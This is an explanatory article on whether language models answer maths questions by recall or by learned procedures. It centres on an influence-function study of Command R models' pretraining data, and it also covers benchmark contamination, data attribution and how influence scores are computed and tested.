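# Pretraining data behind language model reasoning and procedural knowledge

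## Two ways a language model could answer a maths question

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a large collection of documents, and it can then respond to questions in ordinary language, including maths questions. Researchers disagree about where its maths answers come from. Some think a model recalls answers, or pieces of answers, from its training documents, while others think it applies methods learned from many explanations, worked examples and programs.

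In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) gave two prompts to a model from Cohere's Command R series. Asked "What is the tallest mountain in the world and how tall is it?", the model named Mount Everest in the Himalayas and gave its height as 29,029 feet. Told to "Calculate the answer: (7 - 4) * 7" and think step by step, it wrote that 7 - 4 = 3 and 3 * 7 = 21, and concluded with 21. No calculation yields the height of Everest, so a model without a search engine must have stored it. The model could have stored the answer 21 or worked it out, and the text would be the same either way.

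### How a model learns to continue text

A model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are whole words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In *pretraining*, an algorithm goes through a huge body of text and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make each token that actually comes next a little more probable. Nobody labels the passages that teach arithmetic, and any ability the model has to solve (7 - 4) * 7 after pretraining is a by-product of learning to predict text.

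A *base model*, one that has only been pretrained, continues a question the way similar documents do, which may mean an answer or a list of further questions. *Fine-tuning* trains it further on a smaller body of data, typically instructions paired with good responses, so that it answers. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards, say, a correct final result. Pretraining uses far more text than these later stages. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, counted about 4.6 trillion tokens of pretraining text for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, compared with 34 billion from a short intermediate stage and 1.6 billion from everything after that.

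A language model answers a question one token at a time, adding each token to the text before predicting the next. If the user asks for steps, it writes out its intermediate working, called a *reasoning trace*, before the result. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so the 3 that the model wrote for 7 - 4 is already in the text when it continues "3 * 7 =". *Parametric knowledge* is what a model can state from its parameters alone.

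To measure how training data affect an answer, researchers use the answer's *log-probability*, because marking it right or wrong is too coarse to show small changes. Suppose an answer has three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The whole answer has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, and the natural logarithm of 0.36 is about -1.02. A value nearer zero means a likelier answer. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which keeps long answers manageable. With the sign reversed, the log-probability is the answer's information content, here about 1.02 *nats*. By this measure, a document contributed to an answer if its presence in training raised the answer's log-probability.

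### The case for recall

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argued that language models rely on recall in a column for the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, and again at greater length in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024). He sees no sign of principled reasoning in how developers train models or how people use them. He describes what models do well as "a form of universal approximate retrieval".

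Retrieval by a language model is approximate because the model rebuilds a continuation word by word from probabilities, whereas a database returns a stored record exactly. On Kambhampati's account, a language model therefore cannot guarantee to reproduce a complete answer from its training data. According to slides on the same idea from ICML 2024, a machine-learning conference, a table with an entry for every possible run of 3,000 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, would need 50,000 to the power of 3,000 entries. A model with 176 billion parameters cannot hold anything like that, so it has to compress the table. It does this by grouping similar sequences, which gives some probability to sequences that never occurred. Approximate retrieval therefore already allows for a good deal of generalization.

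Kambhampati explains his distrust of correct answers by comparing them to answers in job interviews. The first interviewer to ask why manhole covers are round may have learned something about the candidate, but today a good answer mostly shows that the candidate has practised on a bank of interview questions. A model trained on web-scale text has had a larger question bank than any candidate, and unlimited time to train on it. His argument is broader than his own evidence, which comes from planning tasks, such as stacking blocks in a required order, and from models between GPT-3 and GPT-4, now several generations old.

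He also sets a demanding standard for reasoning. A shortcut that usually gives the right result does not count as reasoning unless the system can establish from first principles that the result is correct. He allows that fine-tuning a model on solved planning problems might raise its scores, but says this would only turn planning into retrieval from memory. Someone who holds this standard could accept that a model has learned a method from examples and still deny that it reasons.

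In a blog post accompanying their paper, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues describe a narrower version of the idea that is easier to test. In this version, the model recalls 7 - 4 = 3 and 3 * 7 = 21 as separate facts and combines them. The formulation is theirs, not Kambhampati's, though they present it as a common hypothesis in the field, and Ruis began the project expecting to confirm it. They note that memorizing answers is a poor strategy for a subject as structured as arithmetic, but think it conceivable for sums this simple.

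### The case for a learned method

The rival account is that the model has *procedural knowledge*, meaning knowledge of how to reach a solution, which applies to many questions of the same kind. It could come from a textbook passage on evaluating brackets first, a forum reply that works through (12 - 5) * 2, or a program that parses and computes expressions. None of these needs to contain the sum in the prompt. Ruis and colleagues favoured this account after tracing the answers of two Command R models to a sample of their pretraining data. They limit their claim to methods within one type of problem, and did not find that practice in one type, such as solving linear equations, carried over to another, such as calculating slopes.

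A method learned from text may be incomplete, or may work only for some ranges of numbers or some phrasings of a question. Unlike a pocket calculator, a model that uses such a method is not guaranteed to get the right answer.

### What each account predicts about the training data

If the model joins up stored facts, it needs 12 - 5 = 7 and 7 * 2 = 14 to work out (12 - 5) * 2, and neither fact helps with the original sum. Documents that supplied the facts for one sum would not be especially likely to help with the other. Recall therefore predicts that a few specific documents have high influence on each answer, that these documents differ from question to question, and that those for the original sum contain the results 3 and 21 in the right context.

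If the model applies a learned method, a page that explains brackets helps with both sums. A document that raises the log-probability of one answer should therefore tend to raise that of the other by a similar amount. Each document should have little influence by itself, because the model would have learned the same method from thousands of others. The influential documents should show how to do such sums, often with other numbers.

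These predictions differ in how well they distinguish between the two ways of answering. Low influence per document is the weakest evidence, because 7 - 4 = 3 is a common fact, and if it occurs in many documents, each contributes only a little to a memorized 3. Overlap between questions is better evidence, though two questions may share influential documents just because they have the same layout. The content of the documents is the most direct evidence, provided that somebody can establish that the answers were there to find.

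A model can also combine memorized results with a general method. In the Command R study, the arithmetic questions used numbers between 0 and 20 and had positive answers. For questions of the form (a - b) * c with whole numbers in that range, 210 subtractions and 400 multiplications cover all 4,200 possible questions. A model with billions of parameters has ample capacity to memorize these 610 results, which are called *primitive facts*. It could then use them in a general method, like a schoolchild who knows the times tables by heart and has learned to do brackets first. If a model works this way, documents about the method should help with every question, and documents with particular results should help wherever those results come up.

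The balance may also vary from question to question. Ruis and colleagues say that models can overfit to test questions that appear often enough in their training data, regardless of how they answer other questions.

### Why a held-out test no longer decides it

The standard way to tell memory from skill in machine learning is to keep the test questions out of the training data. Developers can no longer guarantee this when they train on trillions of tokens from the web. People post test questions on websites and in code repositories, often with the solutions, and later crawls collect them. Test questions or answers that end up in the training data are called *contamination*. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes contamination as nearly inevitable at the scale of current corpora, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes it as likely even when developers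 act in good faith.

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare the result to an exam on which two students both score 92%, one by reasoning through every question and the other by having the answer key beforehand, so the score alone doesn't show which student reasoned.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, reproduced the missing 40% word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, reproduced the missing text in 3.8% of cases and answered 2.4% correctly. On a newer set of problems, Qwen reproduced none of the missing text word for word. Qwen had very probably seen many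 of the MATH-500 problems before.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a stricter test on four newer base models. The experimenters let each model keep generating after it answered a question and checked whether it wrote out other questions and answers from the same test that were not in its input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 0.8%. Marking every leaked item wrong cut ERNIE's GSM8K score from 91.21 to 17.21, which probably overstates the effect of contamination, since the model might have solved some of those problems anyway. None of the four models reproduced any MATH-500 items, but a model may have trained on a question without reciting it unprompted. Contamination evidently varies widely between models and tests.

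Contamination also doesn't establish that a model produced a given answer by recall. Magar and Schwartz, whose work *Excess Separability* (2026) summarizes, found that a model can store a test item without the stored item affecting its answers. *QEDBENCH* (2026) reports a consistent result for university-level proofs. Mean scores on the 88 problems with solutions online and the 126 without differed by only 0.017, with no statistically significant effect for any model. However, the online solutions may not have been in the training data, and a full proof is much harder to recite than a number, so this result is weak evidence about short sums.

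A private test set would not settle the dispute either. Angulo and colleagues point out that keeping questions private blocks only the most direct route for leaks. Other routes stay open, including one they call distributional, where the question is new but its template is so familiar from training that the model bypasses the reasoning the test was meant to measure. This case does not fit neatly into either account. The model has not recalled the question, and Ruis and colleagues would count a method that carries over to new numbers as generalization. Altered problems can test whether the method still works when names change or an irrelevant clause is added. *Measuring what Matters* also warns that partial answers a model has memorized can undermine a test just as leaked questions can, and steps as common as 7 - 4 = 3 cannot be kept off the internet.

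### Finding a cause and finding a match

Looking directly at the training data avoids some of these problems, but there are two different things to look for. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) defines contributive attribution as identifying training data that influenced the model to produce an output. Corroborative attribution finds a source, inside or outside the training data, that supports the output. If a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres, an astronomy page with that figure corroborates the answer even if the page went online after training ended.

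OLMoTrace, a tool built by Liu and colleagues, takes a response from an OLMo model and finds long, distinctive stretches of it that appear verbatim anywhere in the model's training data. For a combinatorics problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, it matched a whole step of the model's working, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. The matching text was in the post-training data, so a search of the pretraining corpus alone would have missed it. Liu and colleagues warn users not to conclude that the retrieved documents caused the output. Even with a match this close, the model might have produced the same line without that document in its training data.

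A training document can also influence an answer without containing it. A program that computes expressions with brackets may have helped to produce the 21 without containing the number 21, so a search for the answer would miss it. Worledge and colleagues suggest that an output might count as memorized when a training source both matches it exactly and has high influence on it.

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) caution in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that a pattern a human reader recognizes in the influential documents may not be what the model learned from them. This problem remains even when the estimate of influence is sound. For example, if the influential documents are full of worked examples, the model may have learned a method from them, or a style of setting out sums.

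Researchers have therefore collected several kinds of evidence. Influence studies estimate which training documents made an answer more likely, for the Command R models and others, and further experiments check whether those estimates reflect a document's method or only its format. Corpus studies count how often a problem's numbers or phrases occur in the training text and compare the counts with the model's accuracy. Training experiments add or remove worked examples, code or other material and measure what the resulting model can do. Other studies rename a problem's characters, change its numbers or write a new problem. Still others edit the trained model's weights to see which abilities change together.

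## How a pretraining document is scored for its influence on an answer

If developers trained the same model again without a particular document, the new model would give the same answer a slightly different log-probability, and the difference would measure the document's influence on that answer. Statisticians call this *leave-one-out retraining*. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, describe it as an idealized method, since it requires a new training run for every document. Two runs on identical data also produce different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the documents vary at random, so the effect of one document only shows in an average over several runs. For the 5 million pretraining documents that Ruis and colleagues scored, even one run per document would mean pretraining each Command R model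 5 million times.

*Influence functions* estimate the outcome from the finished model alone. They originated in robust statistics in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) made them practical for language models with up to 52 billion parameters, and Ruis and colleagues built on that work.

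### From retraining to a formula

Training looks for the parameters, written θ, that give the lowest average loss over N documents. The loss on a document is its log-probability with the sign reversed, so a document that the model predicts well has a low loss. Now give one document an extra weight ε (epsilon). Training then has to minimize

average loss over all N documents + ε × loss on the chosen document

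Suppose the training loss is an average over N documents, and one document's loss is added again with weight ε. Setting ε to 0 gives the original training run, setting it to 1/N amounts to adding a second copy of the document, and setting it to -1/N removes the document. The best parameters depend on ε, and leave-one-out retraining would find them at ε = -1/N. An influence function gives only the rate at which they change with ε at ε = 0. Multiplying that rate by -1/N estimates how they would change if the document were removed.

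The *gradient* of the loss lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. At the best parameters, the gradient of the average loss is zero, since otherwise some small change would lower the loss further. Giving the chosen document extra weight ε adds ε ∇L to this gradient, where ∇L is the gradient of that document's loss. The parameters must then shift by some amount Δθ to bring the gradient back to zero. The *Hessian*, H, is a table of how fast each entry in the gradient of the average loss changes as each parameter changes, so a small shift Δθ changes that gradient by H Δθ. The total gradient is zero again when H Δθ + ε ∇L = 0, which gives Δθ = -ε H⁻¹ ∇L. The parameters therefore change at a rate of -H⁻¹ ∇L per unit of extra weight.

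What researchers want to know is how this shift affects a *query*, which is a prompt together with the model's own answer to it. Call the log-probability of the answer f and its gradient ∇f. The shift changes f by the product of ∇f and Δθ. Dividing by ε gives the influence of the document per unit of extra weight:

influence = -∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L

Here -∇L is the direction in which an ordinary training step on the document would move the parameters, and ∇f is the direction that would make the answer more likely. Leaving H aside, the score is positive when these directions point broadly the same way and zero when they are perpendicular. If the document's loss came only from the answer, ∇L would equal -∇f and the score would be positive. A negative score means training on the document made the answer less likely.

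The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, accounts for the rest of the training data. Suppose one parameter affects the loss on every document in a corpus of 10,000, and another affects the loss on only 100 of them. The average loss then curves a hundred times less along the second parameter, so multiplying by H⁻¹ gives a gradient of the same size a hundred times as much weight there. This is the right correction because one more document changes an average over 100 documents far more than an average over 10,000. So a document on a rare subject can have high influence on questions about that subject, which matters when researchers compare obscure facts with common methods.

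### A case small enough to check

A model with a single parameter, θ, can be retrained by hand. The training data are the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the loss on each is half its squared distance from θ, and the best θ is the mean, 2. The query is 2.5. Its log-likelihood, used here as the log-probability, is minus half its squared distance from θ, leaving out a constant. At θ = 2 that is -0.125.

For the training value 3, the slope of the loss at θ = 2 is 2 - 3 = -1. The average loss has a curvature of 1, so the inverse is also 1. The slope of the query's log-likelihood is 2.5 - 2 = 0.5. The influence is therefore -(0.5 × 1 × -1) = 0.5 per unit of weight. The same calculation gives -0.5 for the training value 1, which pulls the mean down, away from 2.5. The value 2 scores zero because the model already fits it exactly. The three scores add up to zero, as they would for any model at its minimum, because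 the gradients of the training documents cancel there.

Multiplying 0.5 by the change in weight gives a prediction, which retraining can confirm or correct:

| Change to the data | Predicted fit | True fit | Predicted change in the query's log-likelihood | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the 3 (weight -1/3) | 1.67 | 1.5 | -0.17 | -0.375 |
| Add a second 3 (weight +1/3) | 2.33 | 2.25 | +0.17 | +0.094 |
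| Remove one 3 from a set with a hundred copies of each number (weight -1/300) | 1.99667 | 1.99666 | -0.00167 | -0.00168 |

The prediction gets the direction right each time, but with three data points its size is badly off. Part of the error comes from the fit, where the formula still divides by three. This gives a shift of 1/3 in the mean, while the mean of the two remaining numbers shifts by 1/2. The rest comes from approximating the query's log-likelihood with a straight line, although it falls faster and faster as θ moves away from 2.5.

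Both errors shrink as the data grow. With N data points, the true shift after removing the 3 is 1/(N - 1) and the predicted shift is 1/N, which are almost equal when N is large. The error from the curvature of the log-likelihood is proportional to the square of the shift, so it shrinks faster than the shift does. With 300 data points, the prediction is within 1% of the truth. For one document among millions, the straight-line approximation causes little error. It may be inaccurate when a large share of the data is removed at once, or when the model was not at a minimum to begin with.

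### What changes for a large model

Developers stop training a language model before its loss reaches a minimum, partly to save money and partly to avoid overfitting. The loss may also have no single minimum, because a model with enough parameters can fit the data equally well in many ways. Grosse and colleagues cite several studies that found influence functions inaccurate for neural networks, and they attribute most of the error to these two problems.

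Instead of training again from scratch, the score can be defined by giving the document a little more weight in the trained model and letting the parameters adjust. One penalty applies for changing the model's outputs on the training data, and another for moving far from the current parameters. The result is the *proximal Bregman response function*, which is well defined even for a half-trained model. The formula stays the same except that G + λI replaces the Hessian H. G, the *Gauss-Newton Hessian*, approximates the curvature without ever making it negative, and the damping term λ adds a little curvature in every direction so that the inverse exists.

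The drawback is that the score now describes small adjustments to a finished model. Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss events that reorganize a model during training, such as the formation of a complex circuit. A general method for arithmetic might well arise this way, in which case influence scores could identify documents that would strengthen the finished method but miss those that first gave rise to it. Methods that follow a document's effect through every step of training do not need a converged model, according to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), but Bae and colleagues knew of no one who had applied an exact version to a model with more than 300,000 parameters.

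The curvature table is also too large to store, let alone invert. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it has 7 billion rows and 7 billion columns, or about 49 billion billion entries. Grosse and colleagues therefore use an approximation called *EK-FAC* (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). They apply it to the *feed-forward layers*, which process each token's vector separately and hold most of a language model's parameters.

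A feed-forward layer multiplies an input vector by a matrix of weights to get an output vector. For a single token, the gradient for that matrix is the product of the input vector and the slope of the loss with respect to the output. EK-FAC starts by assuming that these two vary independently, which splits the curvature for the whole matrix into two much smaller tables, one for the inputs and one for the output slopes. A matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature table would have a trillion entries, while the two smaller tables have a million each.

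The small tables also give a million directions, each a combination of weights, whose curvatures can be treated separately. The eigenvalue correction measures and stores the actual curvature along each one, which takes another million numbers. Multiplying a gradient by the inverse then means expressing the gradient in these directions, dividing each component by its curvature plus λ, and converting the result back.

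Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC on small regression and image models and on a language model with 810 million parameters, for which they could approximate the proximal Bregman response directly. The EK-FAC scores correlated with that response better than a plain product of gradients without curvature, and about as well as scores from the usual iterative method, which was orders of magnitude slower. They did not test how well the response itself captures what happens in real training.

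### One pass over the documents

Researchers need to estimate the curvature only once per model, but calculating the gradient of every candidate document takes more compute. Doing this for a whole corpus would take about as much compute as pretraining, and repeating it for every query would multiply that amount.

Scoring only documents that share distinctive words with the query reduces computation. Grosse and colleagues tried this and found that it biases the results, because it misses documents that relate to the query more abstractly. This would be a serious problem for the dispute over recall, since a page that works through different sums in different words might never be scored, and the remaining documents would look like evidence for recall.

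The alternative is to go through an unfiltered sample once and score each document against all the queries. This is possible because researchers can first multiply ∇f by the inverse curvature, once per query, and then need only one more product per document and query. Document gradients are too large to store, and loading them from disk takes longer than recomputing them. All the query gradients therefore have to be held in memory together, although each is about as large as the part of the model under study.

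To save memory, Grosse and colleagues compressed each query gradient into a *low-rank approximation*, which stores a large matrix as the product of two thin ones. The compression caused negligible error in their tests. Ruis and colleagues computed the approximation with a faster, randomized method. When they checked it on GPT-2, a small, older model with 124 million parameters, scores from the compressed gradients had a correlation of 0.96 with scores from the full ones. For the larger Command R model, they also split the curvature tables into four blocks to save memory. The same split lowered the correlation on GPT-2 to 0.93.

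Even with these savings, Ruis and colleagues had to estimate about 70 billion curvature values for the Command R model with 7 billion parameters (7B) and about 320 billion for the one with 35 billion (35B). They also had to compute a billion products of gradients, one for each pairing of their 200 queries (100 for each model) with 5 million documents.

### Reading a score

Grosse and colleagues interpret a score of 1 as a prediction that one more copy of the document would raise the log-probability of the whole answer by 1, multiplying the answer's probability by e, or about 2.7. In the example with the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the equivalent figure for the value 3 is 0.17, which is its influence (0.5) times the weight of one copy.

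Influence scores are hard to compare between answers of different lengths, because a longer answer has more tokens that a document can make more probable. Ruis and colleagues therefore divide each score by the answer's information content in nats. A score of 0.1 becomes 0.098 per nat for an answer of 1.02 nats, and 0.005 per nat for an answer of 20 nats.

All the scores for one query have the same divisor, so dividing changes only comparisons between queries, not the ranking of documents within one. Comparisons between queries can be misleading because an answer that the model gives with near certainty contains very few nats, and dividing by a small number can make its scores look large. Before reading the top-ranked documents, Ruis and colleagues also divided each score by the size of the document's gradient to filter out some of the noise. This step does change the ranking, because the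 divisor differs from document to document.

The log-probability covers every token of the answer, including the reasoning trace. When the 7B model worked out (7 - 4) * 7, it began by saying that it would evaluate the expression inside the parentheses, a sentence much longer than the results 3 and 21. A document can get a high score by making such phrasing more likely, without affecting the digits.

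### Approximations in the Command R scores

Ruis and colleagues list the approximations behind their scores. Some, such as compressing the query gradients, had little effect in the GPT-2 test, but others could affect the comparison between factual and reasoning questions.

The scores cover only the parameters of the feed-forward layers and treat the *attention* layers, which move information between positions in the text, as fixed. EK-FAC is not properly defined for attention. Grosse and colleagues accept the omission because most parameters lie in the feed-forward layers and earlier work located factual knowledge there. This justification is stronger for factual questions than for maths. Ruis and colleagues cite research that places some forms of reasoning in the attention layers, and suggest examining how this relates to the low scores they found for reasoning traces. If a model learns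 a method from documents partly through its attention layers, scores that omit those layers would understate the documents' influence, particularly on maths answers.

The calculation also treats the layers as independent, which makes it possible to score each layer separately and add up the results. But it ignores how changes in one layer alter the effect of changes in another. The sum might therefore poorly represent a method that depends on several layers working together. The GPT-2 comparison could not reveal this, since the full version used there makes the same assumption.

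Ruis and colleagues also mixed two versions of each model. They took the answers and query gradients from the fine-tuned models, but computed the curvature and document gradients on the base models. Combining the two amounts to assuming that fine-tuning did not change the effects of pretraining documents.

SOURCE, a method by Bae and colleagues, divides training into stages and estimates how much of an early document's effect survives a later stage. Along a direction in parameter space where the later stage's loss has curvature σ, the surviving share is exp(-ηKσ), where η is the learning rate (the size of each training step) and K is the number of steps. If ηKσ is 0.01, 99% of the effect survives, and if it is 3, only 5% does. The later stage therefore overwrites earlier learning in the directions to which its own loss is most sensitive and leaves the rest nearly unchanged.

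Ruis and colleagues in effect set this share to 100% in every direction. They justify leaving out the fine-tuning stage by citing studies in which supervised fine-tuning mainly enhanced abilities that a model already had. This is a reasonable general rule, but it is least safe for whatever the fine-tuning data covered heavily. If that data included many step-by-step solutions to maths problems, the assumption would be weakest for the answers under study.

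### Testing the scores by removing data

The formula estimates changes in log-probability, but the dispute is about whether models get sums right. Ruis and colleagues knew of no work showing that influence scores also predict accuracy, so they ran their own retraining experiments. In each, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on a dataset and scored every fine-tuning example for its influence on 50 validation examples. They then removed the highest-scoring examples and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the rest five times, with different random seeds. If the scores predict accuracy, these models should be less accurate on the 50 validation examples than models fine-tuned after the same number of examples were removed at random.

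They also compared influence functions with *TracIn*, a 2020 method that takes the dot product of a training example's gradient and a query's gradient at several points during training and sums the results. When only the final model is available, TracIn is a single dot product, which is the influence formula without the inverse curvature. The comparison therefore tests whether estimating the curvature improves the scores enough to justify the extra computation.

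GPT-2 served for the first experiment, with Wikitext-2, a collection of text from Wikipedia. The measure there was *perplexity*, the exponential of the average number of nats per token, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. The other two experiments used Command 2, an earlier 7B model from Cohere, and measured accuracy. DROP consists of questions about a paragraph that may require adding, subtracting or counting, and RACE of multiple-choice reading questions from exams. The results after the largest removals were:

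| Dataset and measure | Examples removed | Random removal | TracIn | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext-2, perplexity | 300 of 4,656 | 22.15 | 22.45 | 23.05 |
| DROP, accuracy | 2,000 of 8,000 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| RACE, accuracy | 2,500 of 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

Removing the documents selected by influence functions hurt performance most in all three cases. On Wikitext-2, it raised perplexity more than either alternative at every number of removals from 50 to 300, though by at most about 4% over random removal. In a companion run that kept the most helpful documents and removed the most harmful, influence functions also gave the lowest perplexity.

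The accuracy results are noisier. On DROP, the advantage over random removal is large enough to take seriously, but the advantage of estimating the curvature is less certain. The gap of 0.05 between TracIn and influence functions is about as large as the spread between repeated runs, and with 1,000 examples removed TracIn did slightly better, lowering accuracy to 0.49 compared with 0.50. Ruis and colleagues suggest this is because they trained for only one pass through the data in the accuracy experiments, compared with three on Wikitext-2, and curvature matters more over a longer run. On RACE, the gap to random removal was 0.07 with a spread of 0.04 to 0.05, and they suspect that the model sometimes overfitted.

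Removing many examples at once is also a crude test of a score designed for one document at a time. If a thousand examples teach the same method, dropping one changes little because the other 999 remain. Dropping all of them may remove the ability, which the sum of their small scores would not predict. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that removing several documents can have effects the scores leave out. They conclude that a significant drop in accuracy supports the method, but that the lack of one is not necessarily evidence against it.

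The greatest limitation is that all three experiments removed fine-tuning examples rather than pretraining documents. The fine-tuning examples came from the same datasets as the validation questions, and the model trained on them for one to three passes immediately before the test. Ruis and colleagues also computed these scores on the fine-tuned weights, so the mismatch between base and fine-tuned models in the Command R study did not arise. Conditions are harder for a pretraining document, because its effect has to persist through the rest of pretraining and then through fine-tuning, and it may have little in common with the question. Ruis and colleagues propose removing part of the pretraining data and retraining a 7B model as a next step, but they did not attempt this because it would take an enormous amount of computing.

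## Which documents influence many maths questions at once

Ruis and colleagues scored every document in their sample against every query, so each query has its own list of 5 million influence scores. Comparing two queries' lists shows whether the same documents made both answers more likely, as we would expect if the model applies one method to both questions. Ruis and colleagues first published the study in November 2024, revised it in March 2025 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in April 2025.

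### The documents and the questions

Cohere trained the 7B and 35B models on the same data. To get a representative sample, Ruis and colleagues went through the data in training order and picked six random documents from each *batch*, the group of documents used in one training step. The sample therefore covers every phase of pretraining. It has 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, or about 2.5 billion tokens. They kept the documents this short because longer passages usually span several topics and are hard to interpret.

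If the whole corpus is about as large as OLMo 2's, at 4.6 trillion tokens, the sample holds roughly one document in 1,800. It would then probably miss a page that occurs only once, but a formula that occurs on tens of thousands of pages would turn up many times.

Ruis and colleagues could use only about 80 questions per model in their main set, because the gradients of all the questions had to fit in memory together. They used 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions, and repeated the experiment with 20 control questions that look like the others but need neither recall nor calculation.

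| Kind of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 40 for each model | Name and height of the world's tallest mountain |
| Two-step arithmetic | 20 for the 7B model | (7 - 4) * 7 |
| Slopes | 20, the same for both models | Slope of the line through (93, 28) and (74, 47) |
| Linear equations | 20 for the 35B model | Solve 5x + 21 = 91 for x |
| Factual control | 10 for each model | Name and height of the tallest mountain on a fictional planet, both given in the question |
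| Reasoning control | 10 for each model | Slope of a line, given that its slope is -22 |

Ruis and colleagues also wanted to study failures of recall, so they chose factual questions that each model answered correctly half the time. Sixteen of the 40 questions are the same for both models. The 35B model's set has more obscure questions, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened.

For the reasoning questions, Ruis and colleagues looked for tasks that each model could do reliably when told to think step by step. They tested the models on 100 questions of each type and kept the types with at least 80% correct answers. No question has a fraction as its answer. As they explain in their blog post, they had to restrict the tasks further to reach 80%. The coordinates in the slope questions and the coefficients in the equations lie between 0 and 100, and the solution of an equation is always positive.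 The 35B model could solve the equations reliably only when the unknown was called x, not y or z. The letter would make no difference to someone who learned to solve equations at school, so the model learned something narrower than the school method.

The slope of a line is its rise divided by its horizontal run, so finding it takes two subtractions and a division. For the points (93, 28) and (74, 47), the 7B model correctly wrote differences of -19 and 19 and a ratio of 1/-1. It then wrote that it would multiply the ratio by -1 to reverse the direction of the line. That would give 1, but the model wrote -1, which is the correct slope. The influence scores also cover this faulty step.

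The control questions test whether similar wording is enough to produce similar scores. One control question for the 7B model states that a line has a slope of -22, asks for the slope and tells the model to think step by step. The model replied that finding the slope requires dividing the change in y-coordinates by the change in x-coordinates, but it repeated the -22 without using this method.

### How alike the scores are

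Ruis and colleagues calculated Pearson's correlation between the scores for every pair of queries, over all 5 million documents. The correlation is 1 when the scores for one query rise in a straight line with the scores for the other, and 0 when there is no linear relationship. Dividing a query's scores by its answer's nats does not change the correlation.

With so many documents, almost any correlation is statistically significant. Chance typically produces correlations of about 0.0004 in a sample of this size. A correlation of 0.0025 would have a p-value (the probability of getting a result at least this large by chance) below 4 in 100 million, the bound that Ruis and colleagues report for many pairs of reasoning questions. The p-values are therefore of little use as evidence, and the size of the correlations matters instead.

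For pairs of factual questions, the average correlation was 0.06 in the 7B model and 0.03 in the 35B model. A document that helped a model name the tallest mountain had almost no tendency to help it name the larva of a housefly. Recall should produce this pattern, which serves as a baseline for the maths questions. Pairs of slope questions had an average correlation of 0.32 in the 7B model and a higher one in the 35B model. The control question about the slope of -22 had an average correlation of only 0.05 with the 7B model's slope questions, although its wording and answer also concern slopes.

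Averages can hide a few very similar pairs among many dissimilar ones, so Ruis and colleagues also compared individual pairs. For each type of reasoning question, they found the highest correlation between a question of that type and one of another kind, which was 0.30 for the slope questions in the 35B model. They then counted how many of the 190 possible pairs within the type had a higher correlation.

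| Questions | Model | Pairs above the threshold | Share | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35B | 138 of 190 | 73% | 0.96 |
| Slopes | 7B | 120 of 190 | 63% | 0.88 |
| Two-step arithmetic | 7B | 84 of 190 | 44% | 0.96 |
| Linear equations | 35B | 34 of 190 | 18% | 0.95 |
| Factual | 7B | 5 of 780 | 0.6% | 0.63 |
| Factual | 35B | 0 of 780 | 0% | none above the threshold |

The threshold is strict because it is the similarity of the most similar pair of questions of different types. Most slope pairs exceed it in both models, so slopes give the strongest evidence that some documents help with a whole type of question. The evidence from arithmetic is weaker, since fewer than half of its pairs exceed the threshold.

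The linear equations barely support the claim. Their average correlation was 0.16, and few pairs of these questions were more alike than the most similar control questions. Ruis and colleagues concede that mostly superficial similarities explain these correlations, and link this to the model's shaky grasp of the task. They count the result as holding in three of four cases, two of which are the same slope questions in different models.

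A few documents have a high influence score for many questions. A page of practice problems on the order of operations was among the ten most influential documents for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions. A page of trivia that gives the height of Everest was in the top ten for only 4 of the 40 factual questions, and it contains the answers to two of them.

Ruis and colleagues found no significant correlation between documents' influence scores for different types of maths question. This is surprising, because the tasks share operations. Solving 5x + 21 = 91 takes a subtraction and a division, and finding a slope takes two subtractions and a division. If documents that teach subtraction made both answers more likely, the scores for the two tasks should correlate at least slightly. Either the models learned to do each task separately, or the scores mostly reflect the parts of an answer specific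 to its task, such as the formula for a slope and the phrases around it.

### Method or layout

Two answers that use the same method usually also look alike, so a high correlation could come from their layout. Ruis and colleagues examined pairs of questions to see what raised or lowered the correlation.

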